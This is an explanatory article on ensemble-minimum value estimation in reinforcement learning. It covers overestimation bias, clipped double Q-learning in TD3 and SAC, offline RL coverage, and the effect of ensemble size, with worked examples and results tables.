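# Valuing actions by the most pessimistic member of an ensemble in reinforcement learning

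## Why a learning agent exploits errors in its own estimates

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns from rewards which actions to take. Many of its methods train several value functions or several models of the world for the same task, and judge each action by the lowest resulting estimate. They use the lowest estimate, even though an average is usually more accurate, because an agent that takes the action with the highest estimate tends to take actions whose estimates are too high.

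### Values and targets

At each time step, the agent observes the state of its environment (for a walking robot, the positions and speeds of its joints), takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and arrives in a new state. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The agent needs a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time, with later rewards counting for less. A reward k steps away is multiplied by γ^k, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now counts as 8.1.

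The Q-value of an action in a state is the expected discounted sum of future rewards after taking that action there and then following a given policy. An agent with exact Q-values for the best policy could simply take the highest-valued action everywhere. Real agents have only estimates, and Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, improves these one step of experience at a time. Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and lands in state s′. The algorithm computes a target,

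target = r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′),

and moves the estimate Q(s, a) a fraction of the way towards it. The usual name is Bellman target, after the equation that ties the value of one state to the value of the next.

For example, take γ = 0.9, a current estimate of 5, a reward of 1, and two actions in the next state with estimates of 6 and 4. The target is 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4. With a step size of 0.1, the estimate moves from 5 to 5.14. Only the reward came from the environment. The 6 is another of the agent's own estimates, used in the target because it is higher than the 4.

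Most interesting problems have too many states for a table of values, so a neural network estimates the values instead. A learned function that estimates Q-values is called a critic.

### The highest of several noisy estimates

If a state has ten actions, all truly worth 0, and each estimate has an independent Gaussian error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the highest estimate has an expected value of about 1.54, even though each estimate is right on average. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces the calculation for fewer options, giving 0.56 for two, 0.85 for three, and 1.03 for four. The bias grows with the number of options, though each extra option adds less.

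If an agent has an unbiased estimate of each action's value and chooses the action with the highest estimate, that estimate will on average be at least as high as the action's true value. The chosen action's estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best action, and its true value is no higher than the best action's. The error, meaning the estimate minus the true value, is therefore at least as large for the chosen action as for the best one. The best action's error averages zero because its estimate is unbiased, so the chosen action's error averages zero or more.

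The size of the bias depends on how far apart the actions' true values are and how correlated the errors in their estimates are. Ten equally good actions are close to the worst case, because only error separates their estimates. The bias shrinks as the true values move apart. Smith and Winkler (2007) upheld this pattern in a correction to their article on the optimizer's curse, after finding that their original simulation had got the amounts wrong. In an example from Ben-Haim's notes, two equally good options have estimates that are each too high or too low by a fixed amount, with even odds. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the agent chooses an overestimated option. If the errors always move together, this happens 50% of the time, and the bias vanishes because an error shared by all actions gives none of them an advantage.

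Q-learning tends to overestimate action values because it uses the maximum of its estimates in place of the maximum of the expected values, as van Hasselt pointed out in *Double Q-learning*. This overestimation does not require random noise. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) proved a lower bound that holds for errors from any source. If m actions have the same true value, and the errors in their estimates sum to zero and have mean square C, then the highest estimate exceeds the true value by at least √(C/(m−1)). For ten actions and C = 1, this minimum is 1/3, which occurs when nine estimates are too high by 1/3 and the tenth is too low by 3.

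The same researchers fitted polynomials to noise-free samples of the true values of ten actions, and the highest fitted value was still above the true value almost everywhere. A more flexible polynomial passed through every sample but made larger errors between them, so it overestimated more. This is a concern for anyone using neural networks, which are also very flexible.

### How the errors spread

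An overestimate in one state spreads backwards to every state that leads to it, because the target for each state contains the estimate for the next one. *Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) describes this as a feedback loop.

A simplified calculation shows how large the overestimate can grow. Suppose every state has ten equally good actions, and every estimate has an average overestimate B plus an independent Gaussian error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest estimate in the next state is then too high by B + 1.54 on average, and the target includes γ times that amount. The overestimate settles where B = γ(B + 1.54), which gives B = 1.54γ/(1−γ). That is about 14 for γ = 0.9 and about 152 for γ = 0.99. The overestimate is smaller in real tasks, because actions differ in value and a network's errors are correlated, but an error of a given size per step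 still produces a much larger overestimate when the agent looks far ahead.

In practice, overestimation errors differ between states and actions, so the targets spread wrong information about which states are better. If all values rose by the same amount, the ranking of actions would not change and the policy would be no worse. Van Hasselt's group found overestimation in DQN, a deep version of Q-learning that plays Atari games from the screen. On six games, DQN's value estimates ended well above the returns its trained policies earned. In two games with extreme overestimates, scores dropped as the overestimation began. The group's modified version, Double DQN, reduced the problem but did not remove it. Nagarajan and colleagues attribute the remaining overestimation to the correlation between Double DQN's two estimators, one of which is an older copy of the other.

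### A policy that climbs its critic

A robot that sets continuous motor torques cannot compare every possible action, as an agent with a joystick can. Actor-critic methods instead train one network, the critic, to estimate Q-values and another, the actor, to serve as the policy. Each actor update finds the direction in which a small change to the action would raise the critic's estimate, and adjusts the actor's parameters to move its action in that direction. The critic's target becomes r + γ Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the actor's action in s′.

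Actor-critic methods can overestimate values even when they don't take an explicit maximum over actions. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) proves this under mild assumptions by comparing two small updates of the same policy. One follows the learned critic, and the other follows the true Q-values, which a real agent does not have. If the steps are small enough, the critic's estimate for the first policy is at least as high as its estimate for the second, because the first update was made to increase that estimate. The first policy's true value, however, is at most as high as the second's. So if the critic does not underestimate the second policy on average, its estimate for the first must be at or above that policy's true value.

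"Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods" also tests for overestimation in practice, using the algorithm DDPG on two simulated legged robots, Hopper and Walker2d. The critic's average estimate rose clearly above the discounted return the policy earned over 1,000 episodes. The paper proposes clipped double Q-learning, which trains critics on targets that use the smaller of two critics' estimates.

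### Online learning, offline learning and coverage

So far the agent has been learning online, meaning that it keeps acting while it learns. Acting helps correct overestimates. If the critic values an action at 9 but the action yields 2, the agent will take it, receive little, and get targets that lower the estimate. This doesn't remove all overestimation, since DQN still overestimated on Atari while constantly collecting new experience. Underestimates don't get the same correction, because the agent avoids those actions and so gathers little evidence against the low estimates.

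In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns a policy from a fixed dataset and never interacts with the environment, so it cannot discover an overestimate by trying the action. This approach suits fields such as healthcare and driving, where trying out a half-trained policy is dangerous. The policy or mixture of policies that collected the data is called the behaviour policy. Suppose the behaviour policy always braked in some state, and the critic correctly values braking there at 5. Swerving is an unseen action in that state, and the critic, extrapolating from other states, values it at 9. The target for the preceding state uses the highest estimate, so it is r + 8.1 instead of the r + 4.5 that the data justify. Because the dataset contains no swerve in that state, no target ever corrects the 9 directly, and more training on the same data only spreads the error to earlier states.

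An agent can exploit errors in its own estimates even when it learns from good data. Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020) note in *D4RL* that strong algorithms built for online use can produce diverging Q-values when they train only on an expert's trajectories. An expert's data are narrow and rarely show what follows a bad action.

The important property of the dataset is its coverage, meaning how well it includes the states and actions that a given policy would visit. The standard definition, given in *A Tutorial* (Che, 2025), is the largest ratio, across all state-action pairs, of the probability that the policy visits a pair to that pair's probability under the data distribution. If a policy spends 10% of its time on a pair that makes up 1% of the data, the ratio for that pair is 10. If the data never contain the pair, the ratio is infinite. Single-policy coverage requires a finite bound on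 the ratio for one policy, such as the best one. All-policy coverage is more demanding because it requires a finite bound for every policy. In Go, as Che points out, almost every position is reachable under some policy, and a dataset spread evenly over all of them would have to be enormous.

### The D4RL benchmark

Most of the offline experiments in this field use D4RL, a collection of simulated tasks with fixed datasets that Fu's team released in 2020. The most common tasks ask a simulated body (Hopper, HalfCheetah or Walker2d) to run forward, and each comes with several datasets:

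- "random", from an untrained policy
- "medium", one million steps from a policy whose training stopped early
- "medium-replay", everything that the medium policy experienced during its training, between 100,000 and about 200,000 steps
- "medium-expert", an equal mix of expert and weaker data

Harder tasks include AntMaze, where a four-legged robot gets a reward only when it reaches the goal of a maze, and Adroit, where a robot hand with 24 degrees of freedom handles a pen, door, hammer or ball.

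Results come as normalized scores:

score = 100 × (return − random return) / (expert return − random return).

A random policy scores 0 and the reference expert scores 100. If random behaviour earns 100 points and the expert earns 3,100, a policy that earns 1,600 scores 50. A policy that outperforms the expert scores above 100. Fu and colleagues warned that researchers who tune a method by testing its policies in the simulator use information that an offline user would not have, so published scores can overstate how well the method would perform offline.

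Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues (2026) write in *Minari* that D4RL is still the default offline benchmark, although it depends on software that is no longer maintained. They regenerated many of its maze and manipulation tasks on current software and built separate locomotion datasets with stronger experts, whose returns are 1.34 times those of D4RL's expert on HalfCheetah and 1.49 times on Walker2d. A score of 100 on those locomotion datasets is therefore a better result than 100 on D4RL, and the two should not appear in the same table.

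### Exploiting a wrong model

Some agents learn a model of the environment before or alongside learning values. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) defines a model as a probability law for the next state together with a reward function. A learned model, which predicts the next state and reward from the current state and action, is called a dynamics model. The agent can start from a real state, apply an action, and repeatedly feed the predicted state back into the model with a new action. The resulting sequence of states and actions is called a rollout, and generating it takes only computation.

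Rollouts from a learned dynamics model give a policy a second set of errors to exploit. Suppose the model was trained on data from a robot walking upright, and it wrongly predicts a burst of speed when the robot leans far forward, where the real robot would fall. Training inside the model rewards leaning, so the policy leans more, and the rollouts move further into states where the model has no data. Each predicted state is also the input for the next prediction, so a small early error can lead the rest of the rollout into states the real robot could never reach. This is the same problem as in the example of the ten actions, with whole policies as the options and their simulated returns as the estimates. In online training the robot would fall and the fall would enter the data, but offline training collects no new data to correct the error. Methods such as MOPO therefore use an uncertainty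 penalty, which subtracts an amount from the predicted reward where the learned models' estimated uncertainty is high.

### Disagreement as a warning

All of these failures occur only when the agent cannot distinguish a well-supported estimate from one that is high by chance. A single network outputs one number in either case, whereas an ensemble, meaning several critics or dynamics models trained for the same job, outputs several. The members usually start from different random parameters and are sometimes trained on different samples of the data. Training pulls their outputs towards the same answer where data are plentiful, but where data are missing, each member extrapolates differently and the outputs tend to scatter.

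The scatter is meant to capture epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data, rather than randomness in the environment. Suppose a slot machine pays 0 or 10 with equal probability. After 10,000 recorded plays, every critic will value a play at close to 5, even though each payout is still unpredictable. After two plays, the critics have little data, and more would improve their estimates. Disagreement is an imperfect sign of epistemic uncertainty, however, because critics with the same design and data can make the same mistake and agree on a wrong value.

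Suppose five critics value one action at 4.8, 4.9, 5.0, 5.1 and 5.2, and another at 2, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The second action has the higher mean, 6.4 to 5.0, but the first has the higher minimum, 4.8 to 2. The ensemble-minimum rule values each action at the lowest estimate any critic gives it, so it ranks the first action higher.

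## The smaller of two critics: clipped double Q-learning

Clipped double Q-learning applies the ensemble-minimum rule to two critics, the smallest possible ensemble. It grew out of an earlier remedy for overestimation, in which one estimate chose the action and another supplied its value. That remedy worked well in small problems where values were stored in a table, and partly worked in Atari games. It left much of the overestimation in place in continuous control, so clipped double Q-learning added the minimum to correct this.

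### One estimate to choose, another to evaluate

Q-learning uses the same estimates to choose the next action and to value it. In 2010 van Hasselt proposed separating the two jobs. Double Q-learning keeps two tables of Q-values, A and B, and after each step of experience it picks one of them at random to update. If it picks A, it finds the action a* with the highest value in table A for the next state, but looks up that action's value in table B:

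target for A = r + γ Q_B(s′, a*).

If it picks B, the tables swap roles. Because each step updates only one table, the luck that made a* look best in A should not also raise its value in B. The agent can choose actions using the average of both tables, so it still draws on all its experience.

Double Q-learning can underestimate the true maximum. Suppose two actions are truly worth 1 and 0, and noise gives the worse one the higher value in table A a quarter of the time. Table B's value for the action chosen using A then averages 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.75, below the true maximum of 1. Van Hasselt proved that with unbiased, independent estimates this average never exceeds the true maximum, and that it falls short whenever an inferior action might be chosen. If all the actions are equally good, the bias is zero.

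A roulette simulation in the same paper shows how large the overestimation can be. The player could place any of 170 one-dollar bets, nearly all with an expected loss of 5.3 cents, or walk away for a reward of $0. After 100,000 rounds in which every action received an update, Q-learning valued every bet at between $22.63 and $22.67. A step size that shrank more slowly reduced this to about $9.60, while Double Q-learning approached the true values much faster. In a small grid world, Double Q-learning also earned clearly higher rewards than Q-learning, even though its value for the starting state was not much closer to the true value.

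### Double DQN and its borrowed second estimate

DQN, the version of Q-learning that plays Atari games, already has two networks. The online network learns continually. The target network is a copy of the online network that DQN refreshes every 10,000 steps and holds fixed in between, so that the targets do not shift with every update. Double DQN uses the online network to choose the next action and the target network to value it, so it needs no additional network. Van Hasselt and colleagues compared the two algorithms on 49 games, on a scale where random play scores 0% and a human player scores 100%. Double DQN raised the median score from 93.5% to 114.7%, using settings tuned for DQN.

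The second estimate becomes more independent of the first as the copy ages. Immediately after each refresh the two networks are identical, so Double DQN is the same as ordinary Q-learning. For this reason van Hasselt's group lengthened the interval between refreshes to 30,000 steps in a tuned version. Nagarajan and colleagues found in 2025 that Double DQN overestimated in 56 of 57 Atari games even with the longer interval. Their alternative trains two Q-functions, each on its own random batches of experience, and uses each to value the other's choices. It reduced overestimation in 42 games and scored higher than Double DQN in 47.

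They then separated the two functions further by giving each its own network, and the estimates often fell below the true values. Giving each network its own store of experience as well lowered the estimates again, but scores on an 11-game subset dropped substantially. So sharing data and parameters does cause overestimation, but it also helps the networks learn.

### Why cross-checking fails in continuous control

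In an actor-critic method, the counterpart of Double DQN uses the target critic to value the next action chosen by the current actor. Fujimoto and colleagues tested this on Hopper and Walker2d and found about as much overestimation as in DDPG, the algorithm they wanted to improve.

They attribute the failure to how slowly the policy changes. In an Atari game, one update can reverse the order of two actions, so the online network may choose an action that the older copy never favoured. An actor that outputs motor torques changes in small steps, so its present action is nearly the same as its action a few hundred updates ago. The target critic has changed just as little. If the actor has been moving towards an action that the critic overestimates, the target critic usually overestimates it too.

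The group therefore went back to the 2010 design, with two actors and two critics. Actor 1 learns to choose actions that have high estimates from critic 1, but critic 1's target uses critic 2's estimate of actor 1's next action. The second pair works the same way, with the critics' roles swapped. This reduced overestimation more than the Double DQN variant did, but some remained.

The remaining bias arises because the critics are not independent. Both learn from the same replay buffer, a store of past transitions that the algorithm samples for training batches. If the buffer contains a lucky outcome for some action, both critics learn to overvalue that action. Van Hasselt's two tables avoided this by learning from separate experience. The critics also train on each other's estimates, so an error in one passes to the other.

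*Adapting Double Q-Learning for Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (Kuznetsov, 2023) tried cross-checking again, noting that the original test had been described only briefly. The new version mixed two actors into one policy and valued each actor with the critic it had not trained against. In preliminary runs on Walker2d and a simulated humanoid, overestimation shrank but did not disappear. Kuznetsov suggested separate replay buffers as a possible remedy.

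### Taking the smaller estimate

Cross-checking goes wrong in states where critic 2, the supposed check, gives actor 1's action an even higher value than critic 1 does. Critic 1's estimate is already likely to be too high, because actor 1 learned to maximize it. Fujimoto's group therefore capped critic 2's estimate at critic 1's, which amounts to using the smaller of the two:

target = r + γ · min(Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′)).

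With a reward of 1, a discount factor of 0.99, and next-state estimates of 10 and 12, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 10 = 10.9. The mean of the two estimates, 11, would give 11.89, and the higher estimate would give 12.88. To save computation, the final algorithm has only one actor, which learns from critic 1, and trains both critics towards the same target, 10.9 in this example.

The reason to use the lower estimate is that the higher one is probably inflated. When critic 1's estimate is higher, the actor has probably exploited an error in critic 1 that critic 2 does not share. When critic 2's is higher, it exceeds an estimate that is probably already too high. However, the lower estimate can also be the wrong one, especially early in training.

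The smaller estimate is never above critic 1's, so the rule cannot add overestimation beyond that of the standard target, which uses critic 1 alone. Some overestimation may remain if both critics are too high. For example, if their estimates for the next state are 10 and 12 but its true value is 8, a target built on 10 is still too high.

The last premise is that underestimation does little harm. Fujimoto and colleagues call it "far preferable" to overestimation because the policy avoids undervalued actions, so their values do not spread the way inflated values do. Later researchers disputed this because the values of avoided actions also go uncorrected.

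The minimum also lowers the value of the action the policy takes, and this lower value enters the targets of earlier states. If the minimum were 1 below the mean in every state, then with a discount factor of 0.99 the shortfall relative to training on the mean would settle at 0.99/(1 − 0.99) = 99. This could be a useful correction or a serious underestimate, depending on how inflated the mean was.

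The paper also mentions the benefit that the rule favours states whose values the critics estimate consistently, because the smaller of two noisy estimates is lower on average when the noise is larger. Suppose two states are both worth 10, and the critics' errors are independent and Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 1 for the first state and 4 for the second. The minimum averages about 9.4 for the first state and 7.7 for the second, so a policy trained on these targets will tend to prefer the first. This benefit also depends on errors that the critics do not share.

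### TD3, step by step

The full algorithm is TD3, short for Twin Delayed Deep Deterministic policy gradient. It adds the twin critics and two other changes to DDPG. After an initial period of random actions, each time step runs as follows:

1. The agent takes the actor's action plus a little random noise, and stores the state, action, reward and next state in the replay buffer.
2. It draws 100 stored transitions at random.
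3. For each transition, the target actor (a slowly changing copy of the actor) gives an action for the next state. The algorithm adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, cut off at 0.5 in either direction.
4. The target copies of both critics value that action. The algorithm multiplies the smaller value by γ and adds the reward to get the target. If the episode ended in failure, such as a fall, the target is the reward alone.
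5. Both critics move towards this shared target.
6. On every second time step, the actor changes its parameters to raise critic 1's estimate, and all three target networks move 0.5% of the way towards the current networks.

The noise in step 3 is called target smoothing. An actor that always gives the same action in a state can settle on a narrow spike in the critic's estimates. With the noise, the target also reflects the values of nearby actions, so a spike raises it less.

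The delay in step 6 gives the critics time to reduce their errors before the actor exploits them. An experiment on Hopper motivated this delay. When the policy was fixed, the critic's values settled at similar levels however fast the target network moved. When the policy was also learning, fast-moving target networks made the values diverge wildly. A poor critic had produced a poor policy, which made the critic's estimates worse.

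TD3 uses the minimum only in the targets. The actor learns to maximize critic 1's estimate alone, so it can still favor actions that critic 1 overestimates and critic 2 does not. The minimum limits how far that error spreads through later targets.

### What the 2018 experiments found

On Hopper and Walker2d, clipped double Q-learning greatly reduced the overestimation that Fujimoto's group had measured in DDPG. To find out whether this improved the policies, they removed or replaced parts of TD3 and tested each version on four simulated robots. The table gives average returns at the end of training, over 10 runs of one million steps with different random seeds. "Retuned DDPG" has TD3's network design and settings but none of its three changes.

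| Version | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 9,533 | 3,305 | 4,565 | 4,185 |
| TD3 without the minimum | 9,793 | 1,837 | 2,579 | 850 |
| TD3 without delayed updates | 9,591 | 2,407 | 4,696 | 3,754 |
| TD3 without target smoothing | 8,988 | 2,393 | 4,034 | 4,155 |
| Double Q-learning instead of the minimum | 9,434 | 1,774 | 3,100 | 2,446 |
| Double DQN instead of the minimum | 10,307 | 2,156 | 3,117 | 1,092 |
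| Retuned DDPG | 8,401 | 1,062 | 2,362 | 564 |
| Retuned DDPG plus the minimum | 6,470 | 1,134 | 3,979 | 3,819 |

The minimum mattered most on Ant, a four-legged robot. Removing it cut TD3's return by about 80% on Ant and by about 44% on both Hopper and Walker2d. On Ant, adding only the minimum to the retuned DDPG recovered most of TD3's score. Replacing the minimum with either older form of cross-checking gave lower scores than full TD3 on all three robots.

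The exception is HalfCheetah, where TD3 scored 260 points higher without the minimum. That difference is small next to the spread between seeds, which had a standard deviation of 859 in the paper's main comparison. The drop is larger in the last two rows, where adding the minimum alone lowered the HalfCheetah return from 8,401 to 6,470. Adding the minimum also did almost nothing for Hopper without the other two changes. Even in the paper that introduced the rule, then, reducing overestimation did not guarantee a better policy.

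In the main comparison, TD3 scored best or tied for best on six of seven tasks against the algorithms of the time. On Ant, its best average return was 4,372, compared with 1,822 for the next best algorithm. But part of its lead over DDPG came from better settings. On HalfCheetah, a standard implementation of DDPG scored 3,306, a retuned one 8,577 and TD3 9,637, so retuning accounts for most of the gain.

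### What the convergence proof shows

Fujimoto and colleagues also proved that clipped double Q-learning converges to the optimal Q-values with probability one. The proof covers finite problems with a discount factor below 1, where the agent stores its values in a table and tries every action in every state infinitely often. The rewards must have finite variance, and the step sizes must shrink at a suitable rate.

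The main step is to show that the gap between the two tables shrinks towards zero. Both tables move towards the same target by the same fraction α, so each update multiplies their gap by 1 − α. If the tables start 2 apart for some action and α is 0.1, the gap is 1.8 after one update and about 0.7 after ten. As the gap disappears, taking the smaller value stops making a difference, so the rule turns into ordinary Q-learning and the older convergence argument applies.

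The proof shows that the pessimism disappears with enough data. But it does not bound the error after a finite amount of experience or show that the rule reduces overestimation. If the two tables start equal, shared updates keep them equal, and taking the minimum has no effect. The proof also extends to a version that updates one table at random, where the tables can differ. In deep networks, the critics differ because they start from different random parameters and because each update also changes their estimates for states outside the batch.

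Approximation errors of this sort can undermine the guarantee. Ren, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning*, analysed a problem with two states and a discount factor of 0.99. In the starting state, the agent can stay for a reward of 1.1 per step or leave for a state that gives 1 per step forever. Staying is worth 110 and leaving is worth 100. They added a random error between −1 and 1 to every estimate at every update, and looked for values that the update would leave unchanged on average.

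Double Q-learning had three such solutions. In one, the starting state had its correct value of 110, but in another it was only 100.16. At that value, staying seems worth just 0.26 more than leaving, so the errors make the agent choose wrongly 38% of the time. Those wrong choices keep the value low. Clipped double Q-learning also has several solutions in a slightly modified problem. Ren's group compares the wrong ones to saddle points, where learning may stall for a long time but not permanently.

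### Soft actor-critic

Taking the minimum of two critics also spread through soft actor-critic (SAC), which Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues developed at about the same time as TD3 (*Soft Actor-Critic*, 2018). SAC's actor outputs a probability distribution over actions, and its objective adds a bonus for entropy, a measure of how random that distribution is. The bonus keeps the agent trying different actions while several still look good. The temperature α (unrelated to the step size above) sets the weight of the bonus relative to reward.

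An early version of SAC did not use the minimum. The revised version trains two critics and credits the rule to Fujimoto's group. A follow-up, *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018), simplified the design by removing a separate network for state values. It also adjusts the temperature automatically to hold average entropy near a chosen level. The target is then

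target = r + γ · [min(Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′)) − α log π(a′|s′)],

where the algorithm samples a′ from the current policy π, and the two estimates come from slowly changing copies of the critics. With the earlier numbers, a temperature of 0.2 and a log-probability of −1.5, the entropy bonus is 0.3 and the target is 1 + 0.99 × 10.3, or about 11.2.

SAC relies on the minimum more heavily than TD3 does, because its actor also learns from the smaller estimate. If critic 1 has a false peak that critic 2 lacks, SAC's actor is not trained to climb it. Haarnoja's group reported that SAC could learn a difficult humanoid task with 21 action dimensions using a single critic, but that two critics made training significantly faster, especially on harder tasks.

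The SAC experiments also suggest that taking the minimum of two critics does not alone make training reliable. On the humanoid, a variant with two critics but no entropy bonus or random policy varied widely between seeds, while full SAC was consistent across five seeds. Using the later version of SAC, the group trained a small four-legged robot to walk in about two hours of real-world experience.

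Standard descriptions of SAC still include two critics, as in *SACn* (2025), which extends the algorithm to use rewards from several steps at once. *Off-policy Reinforcement Learning with Optimistic Exploration and Distribution Correction* (2021) describes the smaller estimate as a lower confidence bound on the true Q-value, treating the gap between the critics as a measure of uncertainty.

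## How cautious the minimum is, and rules between the minimum and the mean

TD3 and SAC take the minimum of two critics, but the same rule works with any number. With more critics, the lowest estimate tends to fall further below the mean, so the agent becomes more cautious even if it has learned nothing new. Several methods use a large ensemble without this extra caution, while a recent one adds caution by subtracting a penalty from the minimum.

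### What the critics have to agree on

An action's minimum over the ensemble exceeds a threshold, such as 5, only if every critic's estimate exceeds it, so one low estimate is enough to keep the action from passing. The minimum also preserves any ranking that all the critics share. If every critic's estimate is higher for braking than for swerving, then braking has the higher minimum, because the critic with the lowest estimate for braking has an even lower one for swerving.

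But the chosen action need not be any critic's favourite. Suppose two critics estimate the values of three actions as follows:

| Action | Critic 1 | Critic 2 | Minimum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 10 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| y | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| z | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Critic 1 ranks x first and critic 2 ranks y first, yet the minimum picks z, the second choice of both. The mean would pick x or y. Which rule does better depends on whether the zeros are accurate.

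Unlike a vote on rankings, the minimum also depends on the critics' scales, so a critic whose estimates are all too high can lose its ability to rule out an action. If all of critic 2's estimates rose by 10, its ranking would stay the same, but x would have estimates of 10 and 10 and would be chosen.

### How far the minimum falls below the mean

With two critics, the mean lies halfway between the estimates, so the lower one is half the gap below it:

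min(Q₁, Q₂) = (Q₁ + Q₂)/2 − |Q₁ − Q₂|/2.

Half the gap between the two estimates is also their population standard deviation (the square root of the average squared distance from the mean), since each estimate is half the gap away from the mean. For estimates of 10 and 12, the mean is 11, the standard deviation is 1 and the minimum is 10. The minimum of two critics is therefore a lower confidence bound, which is the ensemble's mean estimate minus a multiple of its standard deviation, with a multiple of 1.

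With three or more critics, the mean and standard deviation no longer determine the minimum. The estimates 0, 3 and 3 have the same mean (2) and standard deviation (1.41) as 1, 1 and 4, but the minimum is 0 in the first set and 1 in the second. A single low outlier can also put the minimum far below the mean. If nine critics value an action at 10 and the tenth values it at 0, the minimum is three standard deviations below the mean.

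To find the typical size of the penalty, suppose each of N critics draws its estimate independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ. Then

expected minimum = m − c(N) · σ, with c(N) = N ∫ x Φ(x)^(N−1) φ(x) dx,

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ is its cumulative probability. This is a special case of a formula that Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, gives for any position in a sorted sample. The integral is the expected highest of N standard normal draws. Any of the N draws can be the highest, and Φ(x)^(N−1) is the probability that all the others fall below it. By symmetry, the lowest draw is equally far below zero.

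The value of c(N) is about 0.56 for two critics, 1.54 for ten, 2.51 for 100 and 3.04 for 500. These are the same constants that measured overestimation for the highest of several noisy estimates. An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, use an approximation that avoids the integral:

c(N) ≈ Φ⁻¹((N − π/8) / (N − π/4 + 1)).

It gives 0.60, 1.56, 2.51 and 3.03 for the same four ensemble sizes.

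The constant for two critics is 0.56 rather than 1 because σ is the spread of the distribution the estimates are drawn from, while the earlier identity used the spread of the two estimates themselves. Half the gap between two draws averages 0.56σ. The constant also assumes that the critics are independent, but real critics share data and targets. The penalty does not correct an error that all of them share.

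### Ensemble size as a hidden setting

Suppose an action that is common in the data has a mean estimate of 10 and a standard deviation of 0.2. An unseen action has a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of 2. The formula gives these expected minimums:

| Number of critics | Seen action | Unseen action | Higher minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.89 | 10.87 | unseen |
| 4 | 9.79 | 9.94 | unseen |
| 5 | 9.77 | 9.67 | seen |
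| 10 | 9.69 | 8.92 | seen |
| 100 | 9.50 | 6.98 | seen |
| 500 | 9.39 | 5.92 | seen |

The unseen action starts 2 points ahead, but its penalty is larger by 1.8 × c(N), so it loses its lead when c(N) passes 2/1.8, or about 1.11. In a University of Washington table of these constants, c(N) is 1.03 for four critics and 1.16 for five, so the preference switches away from the unseen action when the fifth critic is added.

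The means and standard deviations are the same in every row, so only the number of critics changes the preference. A researcher who adds critics to measure the mean and the spread more accurately also makes the agent more cautious. Caution grows slowly in large ensembles. Going from two critics to ten adds about one standard deviation to the penalty, and so does going from ten to 100. This is one reason SAC-N, the version of SAC that An's group trained on fixed datasets, sometimes needed hundreds of critics.

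The table shows averages, and individual ensembles can differ. With these numbers, an ensemble of two critics would favour the unseen action about 73% of the time, and an ensemble of ten would favour it about 27% of the time.

### Tuning the number of critics

Lan, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *Maxmin Q-learning*, made the number of estimates an explicit setting. For each action in the next state, their algorithm takes the lowest of N estimates. It then uses the highest of these minimums in the target:

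target = r + γ · max over a′ of [min over i of Qᵢ(s′, a′)].

The maximum over actions pushes the target up and the minimum over estimates pulls it down, so the right N could make the two biases cancel. Lan's group calculated the balance for M equally good actions whose estimates have independent errors, spread evenly between −τ and τ. The average bias is

γτ(1 − 2t), where t is the product of k/(k + 1/N) for k from 1 to M.

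For ten actions, a single estimate gives a bias of 0.82γτ. Two estimates reduce it to 0.46γτ, four bring it almost exactly to zero, and eight give −0.40γτ. With two actions, two estimates already make the bias slightly negative. The best number of estimates, N, therefore depends on the number of actions and, in real tasks, on how much their true values differ.

Even if an agent could remove all the bias, it might not learn faster. Lan and colleagues showed this in a small problem where the agent can go right and receive 0, or go left to a state with eight actions that all give the same average reward plus noise between −1 and 1. When the average was 0.1, going left was best, and ordinary Q-learning found the best policy fastest because overestimating the noisy rewards led it to go left more often. Double Q-learning underestimated them and settled on a worse policy. When the average was −0.1,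 Double Q-learning was fastest, followed by Maxmin Q-learning with larger values of N.

Lan's group tested a deep version of Maxmin Q-learning on seven simple video games, tuning N for each game. It did at least as well as the algorithms they compared it with. On Pixelcopter and Asterix, a larger N slowed early learning but led to better final scores.

Taking the minimum over more critics has worked less well in continuous control. In *Controlling Overestimation Bias with Truncated Mixture of Continuous Distributional Quantile Critics*, Kuznetsov, Shvechikov and colleagues (2020) varied the number of critics under SAC's minimum on simulated robots. No setting improved on the published results, with either standard or larger networks. In *Randomized Ensembled Double Q-Learning*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021) found that taking the minimum of more than three critics made training unstable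 on Ant because underestimates built up quickly. They attributed this to the robot's high-dimensional, continuous actions. Their agents also updated the critics 20 times per time step, compared with once in standard SAC, which gave errors more chances to spread.

### Using many critics without the extra caution

Chen's group avoided the problem by choosing the number of critics in the minimum separately from the size of the ensemble. Their algorithm, REDQ, trains ten critics but picks two at random for each update and uses the smaller of their estimates in the target. All ten critics learn from this target, and the actor learns to maximize their mean estimate.

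Chen and colleagues proved that, if the critics' errors are independent and follow the same distribution for each action, the expected bias after an update depends only on M, the number of critics in the minimum, and not on N, the total number. This is because any two critics drawn from ten have the same joint distribution as the only two critics in a pair. In the earlier example, the minimum of a random pair still averages 10.87 for the unseen action, even if the ensemble has 100 critics. A larger N reduces the random variation in the ensemble's mean.

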